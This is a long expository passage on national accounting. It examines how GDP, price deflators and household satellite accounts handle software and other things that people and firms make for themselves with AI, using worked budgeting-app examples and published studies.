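The value of this option depends on the program. Craig Mod thinks TaxBot2000 would be mostly useless to anyone else, and many home-made programs are probably like it. But even a program that nobody else wants can affect businesses. The maker of the budgeting app cancelled a $120 subscription, and Mod was cancelling Quicken.

The missing-price objection is also much weaker when a company sells something similar. The budgeting app does the same job as a product that costs $120 a year, so an accountant has a price to start from. That price is only a rough guide, because a subscription may include customer support and regular updates that the home-made app lacks, while the home-made app may suit its owner better. A program like TaxBot2000, with no close commercial equivalent, is harder to value. But accountants already estimate the value of programs that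 businesses write for their own use, which have no sale price either.

The policy argument applies to software about as well as to housework. An imputed value for the budgeting app would bring in no tax and would not help a central bank judge inflation. But the same is true of home-brewed beer, which the SNA counts, so this argument alone isn't a sufficient reason to treat software differently from beer.

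The employment argument also applies to software people make for themselves, though less strongly. If making an app for oneself counted as production, an unemployed person who built one would be economically active under the guidelines that the SNA chapter cites. But nearly every adult does housework and far fewer make software, so counting home-made software would distort the unemployment rate much less than counting housework. That would change if making one's own software became nearly as common as cooking.

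The exception may date from a time when households made few knowledge-capturing products that anyone would pay for. Coyle gives family photos as an example, and estimating the market value of most people's holiday pictures would make little sense. This is a guess, since the SNA says only that the exception is a convention. If it is right, the convention was a reasonable shortcut for photographs, but it now also covers working substitutes for commercial software.

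The reasons for leaving out household services fit some other uses of AI better. A person who fills in their own tax return with a chatbot's help has performed a service, and the finished return is of no use to anyone else. National accountants could still price this service, because tax preparers charge for the same work. Advice is harder to classify. The SNA treats face-to-face advice as a service but a consultant's written report as a knowledge-capturing product. By analogy, a chatbot's spoken suggestions for a trip would resemble a service, while a detailed itinerary that the traveler saves and reuses would resemble the report.

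## What GDP shows when people make a thing instead of buying it

When people stop buying a service and start doing it for themselves, GDP no longer includes their payments, and it doesn't include the work they now do instead. Economists call this substitution across the production boundary. People often switch because a new tool has made the home version cheaper or more convenient, so a technical improvement can shrink an industry's recorded sales.

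### Razors and barbershops

The classic case is the safety razor. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, used it to help explain why US productivity seemed to grow more slowly in services than in goods. In the 1920s, shaves were still an important part of barbers' sales. By the 1950s, shaves brought in almost nothing, because men had bought razors and shaved at home.

Barbershop statistics left out the time that men saved and showed relatively little progress after 1929. Becker suspected that a measure of all barbering, including shaves at home, would show as much progress as most goods industries had made, though he didn't calculate one.

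His theory treats time as part of what a thing costs:

full cost = money spent + hours used × value of an hour

Suppose a barbershop shave costs 20 cents and takes 40 minutes, including the trip and the wait. A shave at home uses 2 cents' worth of blade and soap and takes 10 minutes. For a man who values his time at 60 cents an hour, the full cost, including time, falls 80 percent, from 60 cents to 12 cents. GDP includes 20 cents for the barbershop shave and 2 cents for the home shave, so recorded spending on shaves falls 90 percent even though he is just as clean-shaven.

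Becker thought the same problem affected retailing, transportation, education and health care, which all use a lot of their customers' time. The opposite distortion can occur when businesses take over work that families used to do. Simon Kuznets, whom Coyle quotes, wrote in 1947 that this shift accounted for a large part of America's recorded growth.

### Banking and travel agents

Coyle's 2019 *Economica* paper on do-it-yourself digital work argues that digital tools have been moving work back into the home. People who once asked a travel agent to arrange a holiday now search for flights and hotels and put the trip together themselves. They also compare mortgages and insurance policies, look for houses and make bank transfers without help from an employee, using their own time, computer and internet connection. In 2016, 63 percent of British adults used internet banking. The same survey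 program found that 46 percent used the web for travel or accommodation and 25 percent used it to look or apply for jobs.

Her main evidence of scale comes from banking. The number of British bank branches fell by 34 percent after 2003, while the share of adults who banked online rose from 30 percent in 2007 to 63 percent in 2017. These figures show that customers changed their habits, but they don't reliably show how much work customers took on. When someone moves money between accounts, the bank's computers now do most of what a teller did, so that part of the work stayed in the market.

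Coyle also uses a simple model in which households divide their working time between the market and the home. As she makes home-produced and purchased consumption easier to substitute for each other, market output falls to between 90 and 72 percent of its baseline. She cautions that this is not an estimate of what happened. Statistical agencies, she writes, do not collect the data needed to measure the shift. A time-use survey would have to separate the time people spend online doing their own paperwork from the time they spend online for fun, and existing surveys did not.

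In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used browsing records to follow American households' home internet use from 2021 to 2024. People who take up ChatGPT may differ from people who don't, so they used each household's browsing before ChatGPT's release to predict how likely that household was to adopt it. They found that adoption substantially increased households' leisure browsing but didn't change the time they spent on productive digital tasks. A Stanford University summary (2026) reports an efficiency gain of 76 to 176 percent for chores such as job hunting, planning trips and shopping.

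If people get more done in the same time, household output has risen, and GDP doesn't count the increase. But the study measures how people spend their time online, so it doesn't show how many stopped paying a travel agent or cancelled a subscription. Its data also end before AI tools became as good as they are now at building working programs for people who can't code.

### The budgeting app in four versions

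In the original budgeting app example, a person builds a replacement for a $120 subscription in five hours and cancels the subscription. If they value a weekend hour at $12, the work takes $60 worth of their time. The figures below cover only the first year, although the app will keep working after that. Assume that all the companies are domestic and no prices change, so nominal spending and real GDP change by the same amount. Assume also, at first, that nobody changes their spending on anything else.

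With a free chatbot, household spending and GDP both fall by $120. The chatbot's owner pays for some extra electricity, but that is an intermediate input and doesn't add to final spending. The person saves $120 and gives up time worth $60, so they are $60 better off. Someone who valued their time at more than $24 an hour would be worse off in the first year.

**A paid AI subscription.** The person pays $240 for a year of an AI service and uses it only to build the app. GDP rises by $120, because the $240 in new spending is partly offset by the $120 saved. The person is $180 worse off, having spent $240 and five hours to save $120. Few people would do this on purpose. A sensible buyer would either pay $20 for one month and then cancel, or have other uses for the subscription worth at least $180. Paying for only one month would lower GDP by $100 and leave the buyer $40 better off.

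**A tool nobody sold before.** The person uses the free chatbot to build a program that tracks an elderly parent's medicines and appointments the way the family wants. They would have paid up to $150 a year for one, but nobody sold it. They have no subscription to cancel, so GDP stays the same. The person gets $150 of value for $60 worth of their time, so they are $90 better off.

**A tool later sold.** The person who used the free chatbot to replace their budgeting app now sells ten copies of the replacement at $30 each to people who never had a budgeting app. Packaging it and answering questions takes another ten hours. GDP rises by $180, which is the $300 of sales minus the cancelled $120. The maker has saved $120 and earned $300, which leaves them $240 better off before tax after subtracting the value of their 15 hours of work.

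| Version | Change in nominal spending and real GDP | Person's benefit after time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | −$120 | +$60 |
| AI subscription at $240 a year | +$120 | −$180 |
| Tool nobody sold before | $0 | +$90 |
| Tool later sold | +$180 | +$240 |

GDP falls in the first version although the person gains, and rises in the second although the person loses. The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the size of these effects, but GDP and the person's well-being can move in opposite directions without any special assumptions.

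The third version may be the most common, because people would never have paid for much of what they make with AI. In *AI and Software Productivity*, the economist Arnold Kling describes building a website with Claude in a couple of weeks, which would have taken him years alone. A reader's comment on the essay describes dozens of technical jobs done at home with AI. The commenter saved thousands of dollars on repairs, money that might otherwise have gone to professionals, but found professional prices "totally prohibitive" for much of the other work. Both accounts come from enthusiasts, and two accounts can't show how common each version is.

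### Does GDP have to fall?

GDP doesn't have to fall when people make something they used to buy. It falls in the first version only because the person puts the $120 aside, and most people who save money on one thing spend at least some of it on another.

Suppose the person spends the $120 on restaurant meals. Spending on apps falls by $120, spending on meals rises by $120, and GDP stays the same in nominal and real terms. The household now has a budgeting app and $120 of meals, where before it had only the app. GDP misses this gain, which accountants would record as $120 of growth if they valued the home-made app at the price of the old one.

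In *Blurring the line*, a short companion piece to her paper, Coyle writes that consumers who save money on encyclopedias by using free products such as Wikipedia can spend it elsewhere, so nominal GDP is unaffected. In the longer paper she says that do-it-yourself services reduce GDP "all else being equal", then adds in parentheses that households will have moved their spending to other things. That qualification is important because a household with $120 to spare will usually spend it on something else.

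The same reasoning weakens the second version. If a person on a fixed budget eats out less to pay the extra $120 for the AI subscription, total spending doesn't rise.

GDP can still fall. A household may use the savings to pay off debt. If many households cancel at once, the app company may lay people off months before the restaurants hire anyone. A more lasting fall could come from people doing less paid work. The maker of the budgeting app gave up part of a weekend, but a freelancer who turned down five hours of work at $40 an hour to build it would lower recorded output by about $200. In Coyle's model, too, market output falls because households spend more of their working time producing for themselves.

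Even in theory, better home tools could lead people to work either more or less for pay. Becker identified two opposing effects. When an hour at home produces more, people have a reason to spend more hours there and fewer at work. But they are also better off, so they want more of everything, including things they can get only by earning money.

GDP can even rise. Suppose the person lives in Portugal and the app company is American. The GDP formula adds the $120 subscription as consumer spending and subtracts it as an import, so cancelling it leaves Portuguese GDP unchanged. American GDP falls by $120 because the United States has lost an export. If the person then spends the $120 at a local restaurant that buys its supplies locally, Portuguese GDP rises by $120.

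So home production with AI doesn't always lower GDP, but GDP leaves out the home-made app in all of these cases.

### Why deflators miss the switch

Real GDP doesn't show the gain when people switch to a home-made product, because the deflator, as statisticians construct it, doesn't fall.

For most household services, BEA estimates how much households spent and divides by a price index for that kind of service, as shown in the tables in *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a chapter of its methods handbook. For example, it deflates spending on dentists with a consumer price index for dental care, and spending on hospitals with a producer price index for hospitals. The consumer price index tracks what people pay out of pocket for specific items in a sample of shops and other outlets, as BEA explains elsewhere in the handbook. Nobody pays for a home-made app, so there is no purchase to put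 in the sample.

Suppose ten households each pay $120 a year for the budgeting app, or $1,200 in total. The next year, five of them make their own instead. The company still charges $120, so the price index stays at 100, and spending and real output both fall to $600. If statisticians instead treated the five home-made apps as the same product at a price of zero, the average price would drop from $120 to $60 and the index to 50. Real output would then be $600 divided by 0.5, or $1,200, which would correctly show that ten households still have a budgeting app.

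Coyle argues that deflators make real GDP too low because they leave out low and zero prices. A national accountant could answer that the index is supposed to track the price of purchased apps, which hasn't changed. Using an index of 50 would bring home production into real GDP through the deflator while nominal GDP still left it out. Coyle replies that a price index is meant to hold the buyer's satisfaction constant, so real GDP is already partly a measure of welfare.

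For things people make at home, the accountant has the stronger argument. If home-made apps belong in GDP, statisticians should include them explicitly and estimate both their value and the time spent making them, since each one took somebody five hours.

Coyle's criticism is much stronger when both products have a price. Suppose all ten subscribers had switched to the $30 app that one of them was selling. Spending would fall from $1,200 to $300. If statisticians treated the cheaper app as the same product, the price index would fall by 75 percent and real output would stay at $1,200. If they treated it as a new product, the index wouldn't fall, and real output would appear to drop to $300. Both apps are inside the production boundary, so that apparent drop would be an error under the national accounts' own rules. Coyle describes a similar problem with home-sharing sites such as Airbnb, whose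 prices were well below those of London hotels. Adding them to the price index in the usual way would still omit a substantial part of the price reduction.

### When a firm stops buying

The most sweeping version of the argument comes from the technology industry. *AI Dark Output*, a 2026 article in SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about chips and AI, uses "dark output" to mean value that AI creates but that GDP, prices or employment figures miss or badly distort. It divides this output into work AI has taken over from people and new work that was previously too expensive. It suggests that dark output could eventually make up most economic activity.

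The article gives the example of a firm that pays an outside provider $10,000 for a human resources service. The firm then does the work itself with $10 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models. According to the article, GDP falls by $9,990.

That would be roughly right for a household that saved the money, but wrong for a firm buying an ordinary service. A firm's purchase of HR services is an intermediate input, which GDP includes only through the price of what the firm sells. Suppose the firm makes furniture, sells $100,000 of it to households and buys nothing else from other companies.

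| | Buys the HR service | Does it with AI, same prices | Does it with AI and cuts prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,010 |
| HR provider's value added | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Furniture maker's value added | $90,000 | $99,990 | $90,000 |
| Nominal GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,010 |

If the furniture maker keeps its prices the same, the $9,990 becomes profit and GDP doesn't change. If it passes the whole saving on to customers, nominal GDP falls by $9,990. But statisticians can see in the shops that furniture is about 10 percent cheaper, and once they deflate by the lower price, real GDP is still $100,000. Real GDP would rise if customers bought more furniture at the new price or if the HR provider's staff found other productive work.

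The main difference between firms and households is that a firm still has something to sell after it replaces a purchased service with AI, so the saving can reach GDP through its profits or prices. A household that makes its own budgeting app sells nothing, so there is no later sale through which the gain could appear in GDP.

The article's arithmetic works better when the firm's purchase counts as investment. If the firm pays $10,000 for a custom program it will use for years, GDP includes the program as a final product. If an employee writes the same program with $10 of tokens and an hour's work, GDP includes it only at what it cost to make, so recorded investment is almost $10,000 lower.

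### How statisticians deflate services

SemiAnalysis also argues that the accounts can't register productivity gains in services. For example, legal work has no standard unit, so statisticians measure its quantity by dividing lawyers' receipts by a price index. The article says this method treats lower receipts as lower output, and it calls the price index for legal services "effectively an employment cost index".

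The description of the method is broadly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If lawyers' receipts fall from $100 million to $80 million while their prices fall by half, the method shows real output rising 60 percent, to $160 million. Productivity gains can show up in real output as long as the price index captures the lower prices.

The article says a price index for legal work may be misleading, because AI takes over the simplest documents first, which leaves lawyers with the expensive work and raises their average price. Suppose a lawyer handles one will for $150 and one contract dispute for $1,050, for an average of $600. If a chatbot writes the will instead, the lawyer's average bill rises by 75 percent. But an index that compares the price of each job with its price a year earlier wouldn't rise, because a contract dispute still costs $1,050. The consumer price index is meant to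 follow specific items in this way. Statisticians may struggle to find the same legal job twice, which is a fair reason to doubt the index, but that problem is separate from the shift toward expensive work.

Some evidence also suggests that legal price indexes respond to competition. In a 2019 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Joseph Valentine reports that the producer price index for legal services rose an average of 4.61 percent a year from 2002 to 2008 but only 3.01 percent from 2009 to 2018. After the financial crisis, corporate clients demanded discounts and flat fees and sent routine work to cheaper providers, while self-help legal software began to compete for individuals and small businesses. Valentine's statistical test shows only that the trend changed after the crisis, not how much of the slowdown came from software. But there would be no reason for flat fees to affect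 an index that simply tracked lawyers' pay.

Measured legal prices have kept rising since AI chatbots became common. BLS's *Producer Price Index* for legal services was 7.5 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to preliminary figures. BEA's price index for legal services bought by households rose 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026) in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Lawyers may have charged more for the work they still got. Neither index includes the cost of drafting a will with a chatbot, so both could rise even if thousands of people stopped hiring lawyers for wills.

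SemiAnalysis is right about those people. When someone drafts a will with AI instead of paying a lawyer, the lawyer's fee disappears. Because the price of a lawyer's will stays the same, real legal output falls, even though the person may have an equally good will. The article doesn't mention another weakness in the early figures. BEA's first quarterly estimates of spending on some services, including private hospitals, are based partly on employment, hours and earnings because receipts aren't yet available. If a hospital used AI to treat the same number of patients with fewer staff, the first estimate could show a decline that later data would correct.

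The SemiAnalysis newsletter's best-known figure, $1.5 trillion, is the labor cost of tasks for which it found credible evidence that AI could help workers or replace them. The figure is not an estimate of what GDP misses. SemiAnalysis says to read it as "exposed labor, not missing output", and adds that most of the evidence so far points to AI helping workers. The figure covers only paid jobs, because SemiAnalysis had no auditable data on how people use AI at home and deliberately left out household work.

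## How self-made software is valued, in firms and at home

When a company writes a program for its own use, there is no sale price to include in GDP. National accountants call this own-account production and usually value the program at what it cost to make. They could value software that people make at home the same way if the System of National Accounts (SNA) didn't exclude it.

### Adding up the costs

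Cost is only the SNA's second choice. According to the draft chapters that the UK Statistics Authority published, accountants should value output for own use at the price it would fetch if the producer sold it. This works only if enough products of the same kind change hands to give a reliable price. A farmer's potatoes meet that condition, but a program that a company wrote around its own customers and stock list usually doesn't. Accountants then use the sum of costs:

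value of own-account software = (programmers' pay × share of time spent on development) + other costs + mark-up

Pay includes benefits such as pensions. Other costs include electricity, supplies, overheads and the use of computers. The mark-up represents the profit a seller would have made. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adds an assumed profit margin to approximate a market price, as the economist Josh Martin explains in a blog post. BEA instead adds a measure of capital services, which covers depreciation and a return on the equipment the programmers use.

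Suppose a plumbing company employs a programmer for $100,000 a year plus $25,000 in benefits. The programmer spends half the year writing a bookkeeping program that the company will use for several years, so the labor cost is $62,500. Electricity and supplies cost $7,500, and the use of computers and office space, including a return on that capital, costs $10,000. The national accounts record the program as an $80,000 investment.

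Counting the program raises GDP by the full $80,000. If the company sells $1 million of plumbing to households and buys only from domestic suppliers, GDP includes $1 million without the program and $1.08 million with it. The programmer's wages were already part of the $1 million, because the company paid them out of its plumbing sales, so the extra $80,000 appears as profit on the income side.

Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) give a similar example in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A phone company builds an AI customer-service program in-house, with $50 of research and $50 of software development. The accounts show $100 of investment and $100 of operating surplus, which is roughly profit before depreciation.

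BEA treats software differently if a company writes it to sell copies. It counts the cost of writing the original as investment in research and development (R&D) and counts the copies separately when customers buy them. The company behind the $120 budgeting app therefore adds to GDP twice, once when it develops the app and again when households subscribe.

### How much time goes into development

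Employers don't report how many hours their programmers spend on new software, so statisticians have to assume a share. BEA multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wages, then halves the result because it assumes these workers spend only about half their time developing new or significantly improved software for their employers. It also subtracts the wages that software firms pay to produce custom programs for sale, because the accounts already include those programs at their sale price.

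The assumed share has a large effect on the result. BEA estimates benefits and purchased inputs in proportion to pay, so an error in the share also affects those estimates. If all other costs in the plumbing example were proportional to pay, the program's estimated value would be $96,000 with a 60 percent share and $64,000 with a 40 percent share.

The ONS counts a share of pay that varies by occupation. Martin's *Methodological Developments for the Estimation of Own-account Software Investment in the UK* (2022) works out these shares for the UK's newest occupational codes. Calderon and Rassier (2022) used online job advertisements to estimate shares for valuing the data that American firms produce for themselves. They multiplied the fraction of jobs in an occupation that involve the relevant work by the average share of time spent on it in those jobs. If 40 percent of analysts had such jobs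 and spent half their time on the work, 20 percent of all analysts' pay would count.

Job advertisements can be misleading, however. Coyle and Poquiz note that some employers ask for several programming skills when the job mainly involves spreadsheets. They suggest that labor force surveys collect more detail on workers' tasks and the time each one takes.

Estimates of software investment also depend on the survey used. The ONS used an employer survey from April 2020, when Britain was in lockdown, to estimate own-account software investment until the end of 2021. Its figures were roughly flat in 2020 and fell by about 15 percent in 2021. When Martin repeated the calculation with a quarterly labor survey, investment rose quickly in 2020 and kept rising in 2021 before leveling off. An earlier processing error in the official figures complicates the comparison, but the two surveys had given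 similar results from 2002 to 2019.

AI creates another difficulty for methods that rely on occupations. If a plumbing company's accountant writes a scheduling program with a chatbot in an afternoon, BEA's method doesn't count that time, because the accountant is neither a programmer nor a systems analyst. GDP may therefore miss some of the software people make at work, as it does at home, even though the SNA includes software that businesses make.

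### AI on the list of assets

The 2025 SNA lists AI as a distinct type of software, so an AI system, like any other program, counts as an asset if its owner will use it in production for more than a year. Accountants also value it in the same way as other software.

Highfill and colleagues, who work at BEA, count the research behind AI, the machinery that makes its chips and the software that contains it, but they don't regard AI itself as a type of asset. This disagreement has little effect on total GDP, because software counts as investment either way. It mainly affects whether readers of the accounts can see how much of that investment is AI. They can't see this in BEA's current tables, because AI software has no separate entry.

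Highfill and colleagues also consider a software firm that uses AI to make software for sale. The firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator, makes a custom program with it and sells the program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added and $75 is the software firm's. The software firm pays $55 of its $75 in wages and keeps $20.

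Highfill and colleagues warn that putting AI's contribution to the program at $25 ignores any increase in the firm's productivity. Such gains should appear in the firm's operating surplus, but nobody can separate them from the rest of it.

Suppose the firm had made the same program for its own use. The program would enter GDP at the sum of its costs, which is $80 ($25 for the code generator and $55 in wages) plus a return on the firm's equipment. If a better code generator then cut the wages to $5, a firm selling the program might still charge $100, at least until competitors caught up. The program made for own use would enter GDP at only $30 plus the return, although it does the same job.

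### When the code costs almost nothing

Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI undermines cost-based valuation because people can now produce software, designs and writing at a marginal cost close to zero. They don't think market prices solve the problem. For a song made with AI, for example, it isn't clear whether to measure output by length or complexity, or whether to use the price of a Taylor Swift song. Software is just as hard to measure, since a short program can be more useful than a long one.

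In the plumbing example, suppose AI lets the programmer finish the bookkeeping program in one 40-hour week instead of half a year. At $62.50 an hour including benefits, the labor costs $2,500. With another $500 for AI and other costs, the program enters GDP at $3,000 instead of $80,000. The company has the same program, but recorded investment has fallen by 96 percent. If AI could write the program in a minute for a few cents, recorded investment would be close to zero.

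A national accountant could defend valuing the program at $3,000. If any plumbing company can get such a program for that amount, no seller could keep charging $80,000. GDP likewise counts tap water at its low price, even though it is extremely useful. A fall in the program's value is therefore correct in nominal GDP, provided that its market price would have fallen too.

The defense is weaker for real GDP, which is supposed to track the quantity of software. Suppose the programmer still spends half the year on development, at the same total cost of $80,000, but now finishes ten programs instead of one. Nominal investment doesn't change. If statisticians deflate it with an index of programmers' pay, real investment doesn't change either, and the nine extra programs go unrecorded. If they deflate it by the cost per program instead, which has fallen by 90 percent, real investment rises from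 $80,000 to $800,000.

BEA's deflator for own-account software combines the price of packaged software with an index of input costs, including programmers' wages. BEA adjusts the input-cost index for productivity, relying mainly on a productivity index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A sudden jump in what programmers can produce would affect the deflator only to the extent that it changed the productivity index or the price of packaged software.

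In a background document on the 2025 SNA, the UN Statistics Division expects that applying the sum-of-costs method more consistently to investment for own use and to non-market output may significantly affect GDP.

### Open-source software

A program's cost can also differ greatly from its usefulness when many people use it. When a company's employee writes an open-source program, investment in GDP includes the cost of writing it, but the SNA records nothing for free copies, even if 10,000 other companies use them.

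In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that writing the most widely used open-source software once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses it had to write its own version, the total cost would be about $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much.

The $8.8 trillion figure overstates what companies would pay, because without the free versions many of them would share the work, buy a common product from a software company or do without. But even 1 percent of it is $88 billion, about 21 times the cost of writing the software once.

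A home-made budgeting app with only one user can still be worth more than it cost to make, because the maker may get years of use out of a few hours' work.

### What American households invent

Sichel and Von Hippel (2020) used a cost-based method in *Household Innovation and R&D* to value products that American households invent for themselves. They used a December 2010 survey that counted an invention only if it was a new or modified product, was for personal or family use, and worked better in some useful way than products already on the market.

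The survey left out anything people made for their jobs or for sale, as well as artistic works, social media posts and Wikipedia entries. Inventions that fit the definition include an iPhone app that a colorblind person made to identify the colors in front of the camera, a jig for painting arrows, and a cloth panel for fastening a winter coat over a baby carrier.

The survey implied that 5.2 percent of American adults, or 11.7 million people, had invented or improved a product. They spent an average of 9.9 days a year on this work. Sichel and Von Hippel use a value of $1,531 for that time, at an average wage, and add $194 for materials and other expenses:

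11.7 million people × $1,725 each = about $20.2 billion in 2010

The American survey covered only inventions that met a personal need, so the estimate based on it was multiplied by 1.5 to include work that people did for fun, to learn something or to help others. The multiplier came from surveys in China, Finland and the United Arab Emirates, and it also included a small number of inventions made for money. The resulting estimate for 2010 was $30.3 billion.

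They then projected the total forward to 2017. Household R&D would have reached $39 billion if it had grown as fast as nominal GDP, or $44 billion if it had grown as fast as business R&D. They prefer the second figure, which equals 11.2 percent of the R&D that American businesses funded.

About $5 billion of the $44 billion was spending on materials and other items that GDP already counted as consumption. Counting household R&D as investment would therefore have added the other $39 billion to GDP, raising it by about 0.2 percent.

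Sichel and Von Hippel consider this a conservative estimate. It covers new products but almost no new services or processes, which people tend to forget when they fill in questionnaires. Someone is more likely to remember building a device to help a relative out of bed than working out a better way to lift them. Sichel and Von Hippel also scaled up their figures to allow for services, which gave a range of $126 billion to $143 billion for 2017, but they call this adjustment speculative and don't use it in their main results.

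The estimate also leaves out benefits to other people. About 6 percent of respondents said that other people or a company had adopted their invention. Most inventors had no patent, copyright or other protection, so they probably received nothing in return. As with open-source software, the cost of making something once doesn't include its value to everyone else who uses it.

The $44 billion estimate is also uncertain. Only 1,992 of the 25,200 people who received the questionnaire responded, or about 8 percent. If inventors were more likely to respond, and the survey's methods didn't correct for this, the estimate would be too high. The survey covered a single year, so the 2017 figure depends on assumed growth. Sichel and Von Hippel present their estimate as an order of magnitude.

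The $44 billion estimate of American spending is an even rougher guide to home-made software. The American results have no separate category for software, though some of the inventions contained it. Software made up 6 percent of household inventions in Finland and 11 percent in Canada. If similar shares applied to American spending, software would account for roughly $2.6 billion to $4.8 billion. But this assumes that software projects cost about as much as other inventions, which the survey doesn't show.

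The definition would also exclude the budgeting app, because it only does the same job as an existing subscription. Craig Mod's TaxBot2000, which has no close commercial equivalent, would come closer to qualifying.

The survey predates generative AI by more than a decade. Many more people can now write software, but each program takes much less time. If the average time per project fell from 9.9 days to one day, people would have to complete about ten times as many projects to keep the estimated value of their time the same. A cost-based estimate could therefore fall even as households made more programs.

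### Three ways to price the budgeting app

The budgeting app took its maker five hours and replaced a subscription that cost $120 a year. Its value can be estimated from the maker's time, the cost of hiring a programmer or the price of the subscription. The calculations below use invented wages and working times and ignore the tiny cost of electricity and laptop wear.

If the maker values a weekend hour at $12, as in the earlier example, their five hours are worth $60. At the average wage behind Sichel and Von Hippel's estimate, which works out to about $19 an hour for an eight-hour day, the same time would be worth about $97. The chatbot was free, but paying $20 for a month's access would have added $20 to the sum of costs.

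For the second method, assume a freelance programmer charges $60 an hour. With the same chatbot, the programmer might finish the app in three hours and charge $180. Writing it by hand might take 40 hours and cost $2,400.

The third method starts from the $120 subscription and counts the payments saved over the app's life. If the app works for three years without repairs, it saves three annual payments of $120. At a discount rate of 7 percent, which BEA uses to value future income from films and books, payments due now, in one year and in two years are together worth about $337 today.

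| Method | Assumption | Value of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's time | 5 hours at $12 | $60 |
| Maker's time | 5 hours at about $19 | $97 |
| Price of the subscription | One year | $120 |
| Hired programmer with AI | 3 hours at $60 | $180 |
| Price of the subscription | Three years, discounted at 7 percent | $337 |
| Hired programmer without AI | 40 hours at $60 | $2,400 |

The highest value is 40 times the lowest, mostly because the calculations assume different technologies. The $2,400 is what the app would have cost before AI could write it. Hardly anyone would pay that much to replace a $120 subscription, so valuing the app at $2,400 would greatly overstate what the household produced.

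The $60 is closer to a minimum. The maker chose to spend five hours on the app, so they presumably expected it to be worth at least $60. Sichel and Von Hippel justify their method by assuming that people keep working on a project until a little more work would be worth no more than it costs. Even if that is true of the last hour, the earlier hours may have been worth far more. For example, the first four hours might produce a working budget, and the fifth might only improve its charts.

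The subscription price best fits the SNA's preference for market prices, because companies sell many budgeting apps. An accountant would have to adjust that price for the support and updates that the home-made app lacks, and for the risk that the app breaks when a bank changes its file format. The choice between $120 and $337 depends on how long the app lasts, which neither the maker nor the accountant knows when the app is new.

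AI could also lower market prices if competition from home-made software became strong enough, though prices would probably fall more slowly than costs. If thousands of people built their own apps and the company halved its subscription to $60 to keep its remaining customers, the home-made app's three-year value would fall to about $168, even though the app worked as well as before.

The program in the earlier example, which tracks an elderly parent's medicines, has no subscription price on which to base its value. An accountant could value it at $60 for the maker's time or $180 for a programmer's time, but neither figure is based on the $150 a year it was worth to its maker.

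### Consumption or investment

If GDP counted the app, accountants would also have to decide whether it was consumption or investment. A business would count a program that lasts three years as an investment. But GDP counts the household laptop that runs the app as consumption, so it would be strange to count the app itself as an investment.

Software that someone makes to keep a private budget isn't an asset under the System of National Accounts (SNA). The SNA counts software as an asset only if its owner uses it in production, and it doesn't count keeping a private budget as production.

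Sichel and Von Hippel depart from this practice and treat household inventions as investment, because the inventions provide benefits for years.

Whether accountants treated the app like a laptop or like an owner-occupied house, GDP would rise by the same amount in the year the person made it, but the effect could differ afterward. Suppose they valued the app at $337. If they treated it like a laptop, it would add $337 to GDP in the first year and nothing after that. If they treated it like a house, it would add $337 of investment and then $120 a year for the service it provides, for a total of $697 after three years of service.

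GDP already treats houses this way, counting both their construction and their imputed rent, even though it looks like double counting. Accountants subtract the wear on such assets only when they calculate net measures of output.

The same choice would affect Sichel and Von Hippel's 0.2 percent, which includes only new investment. They also estimated that by 2017 American households had accumulated inventions worth $252 billion, about as much as their appliances. Using a 7 percent return and 15 percent annual depreciation, and adjusting for price changes, they calculated that these inventions provided services worth $50 billion a year, or $396 per household. Counting these services as well as new investment, as GDP does for housing, would add $89 billion, or nearly 0.5 percent of GDP.

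## Valuing household work by the hour, and what AI does to the estimate

Sichel and Von Hippel valued household inventions mainly by the time people spent on them. Statisticians use much the same method for cooking, cleaning, childcare and other unpaid work at home. They publish the results in household satellite accounts, separate from GDP.

The usual method for household satellite accounts values work by how long it takes, so it can undervalue what people make for themselves with AI, which they often use to save time. These accounts otherwise seem like the natural place to record such work.

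### Hours times a wage

The American account starts from time diaries. For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers ask one person in each household to account for how they spent a day. Statisticians sort the answers into activities and keep those that people could pay someone else to do. They multiply the hours by a wage and add the services of household equipment, such as ovens, washing machines and cars:

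value added = hours × wage + services of equipment

Unlike GDP, a satellite account treats a washing machine as an investment, as if the household were a small business. The value of the machine's services each year is its depreciation plus a return on the money tied up in it. If a $900 machine lasts nine years and the return is 5 percent, its services are worth $145 in the first year ($100 of depreciation and $45 of return).

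For 2004, Landefeld and colleagues valued unpaid household services at $2,220 billion and the services of consumer durables at $865 billion. They added $36 billion for the public roads that households use. Including all three raised their estimate of GDP by 27 percent, from $11,734 billion to $14,855 billion.

The result depends heavily on the wage. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *5 new insights into unpaid care* (2026), unpaid care in Australia was worth A$461 billion in the September quarter of 2025 at replacement cost, but only A$306 billion at the minimum wage. (The bureau's definition of care includes cooking, shopping and housework.)

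### What the American accounts show

Bridgman, Dugan and colleagues applied this method to 45 years of American data in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts, 1965–2010* (2012). They found that including household production would have added 39 percent to GDP in 1965 and 26 percent in 2010. Including it lowers nominal GDP growth over the period from 6.9 to 6.7 percent a year.

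The broader total grew more slowly than GDP because the value of household work shrank relative to GDP. The total was 1.39 times GDP in 1965 and 1.26 times in 2010, so the ratio fell by about 0.2 percent a year. Inflation doesn't explain the gap, because Landefeld and colleagues found a similar one in real terms. They estimated that including household work lowers real growth for 1965 to 2004 from 3.1 to 2.9 percent a year.

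The main cause was women's move into paid work, which added their wages to GDP without subtracting the housework they gave up.

We can also use the yearly diaries to test whether people do more household work when paid work is scarce. From 2007 to 2010, American unemployment rose from about 6 to 9 percent, yet average household work fell from 24.2 to 21.5 hours a week. Bridgman and colleagues suggest that the long downward trend may have hidden any effect of the recession. They cite a study by Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, who compared states and found that household work increased where the recession was more severe.

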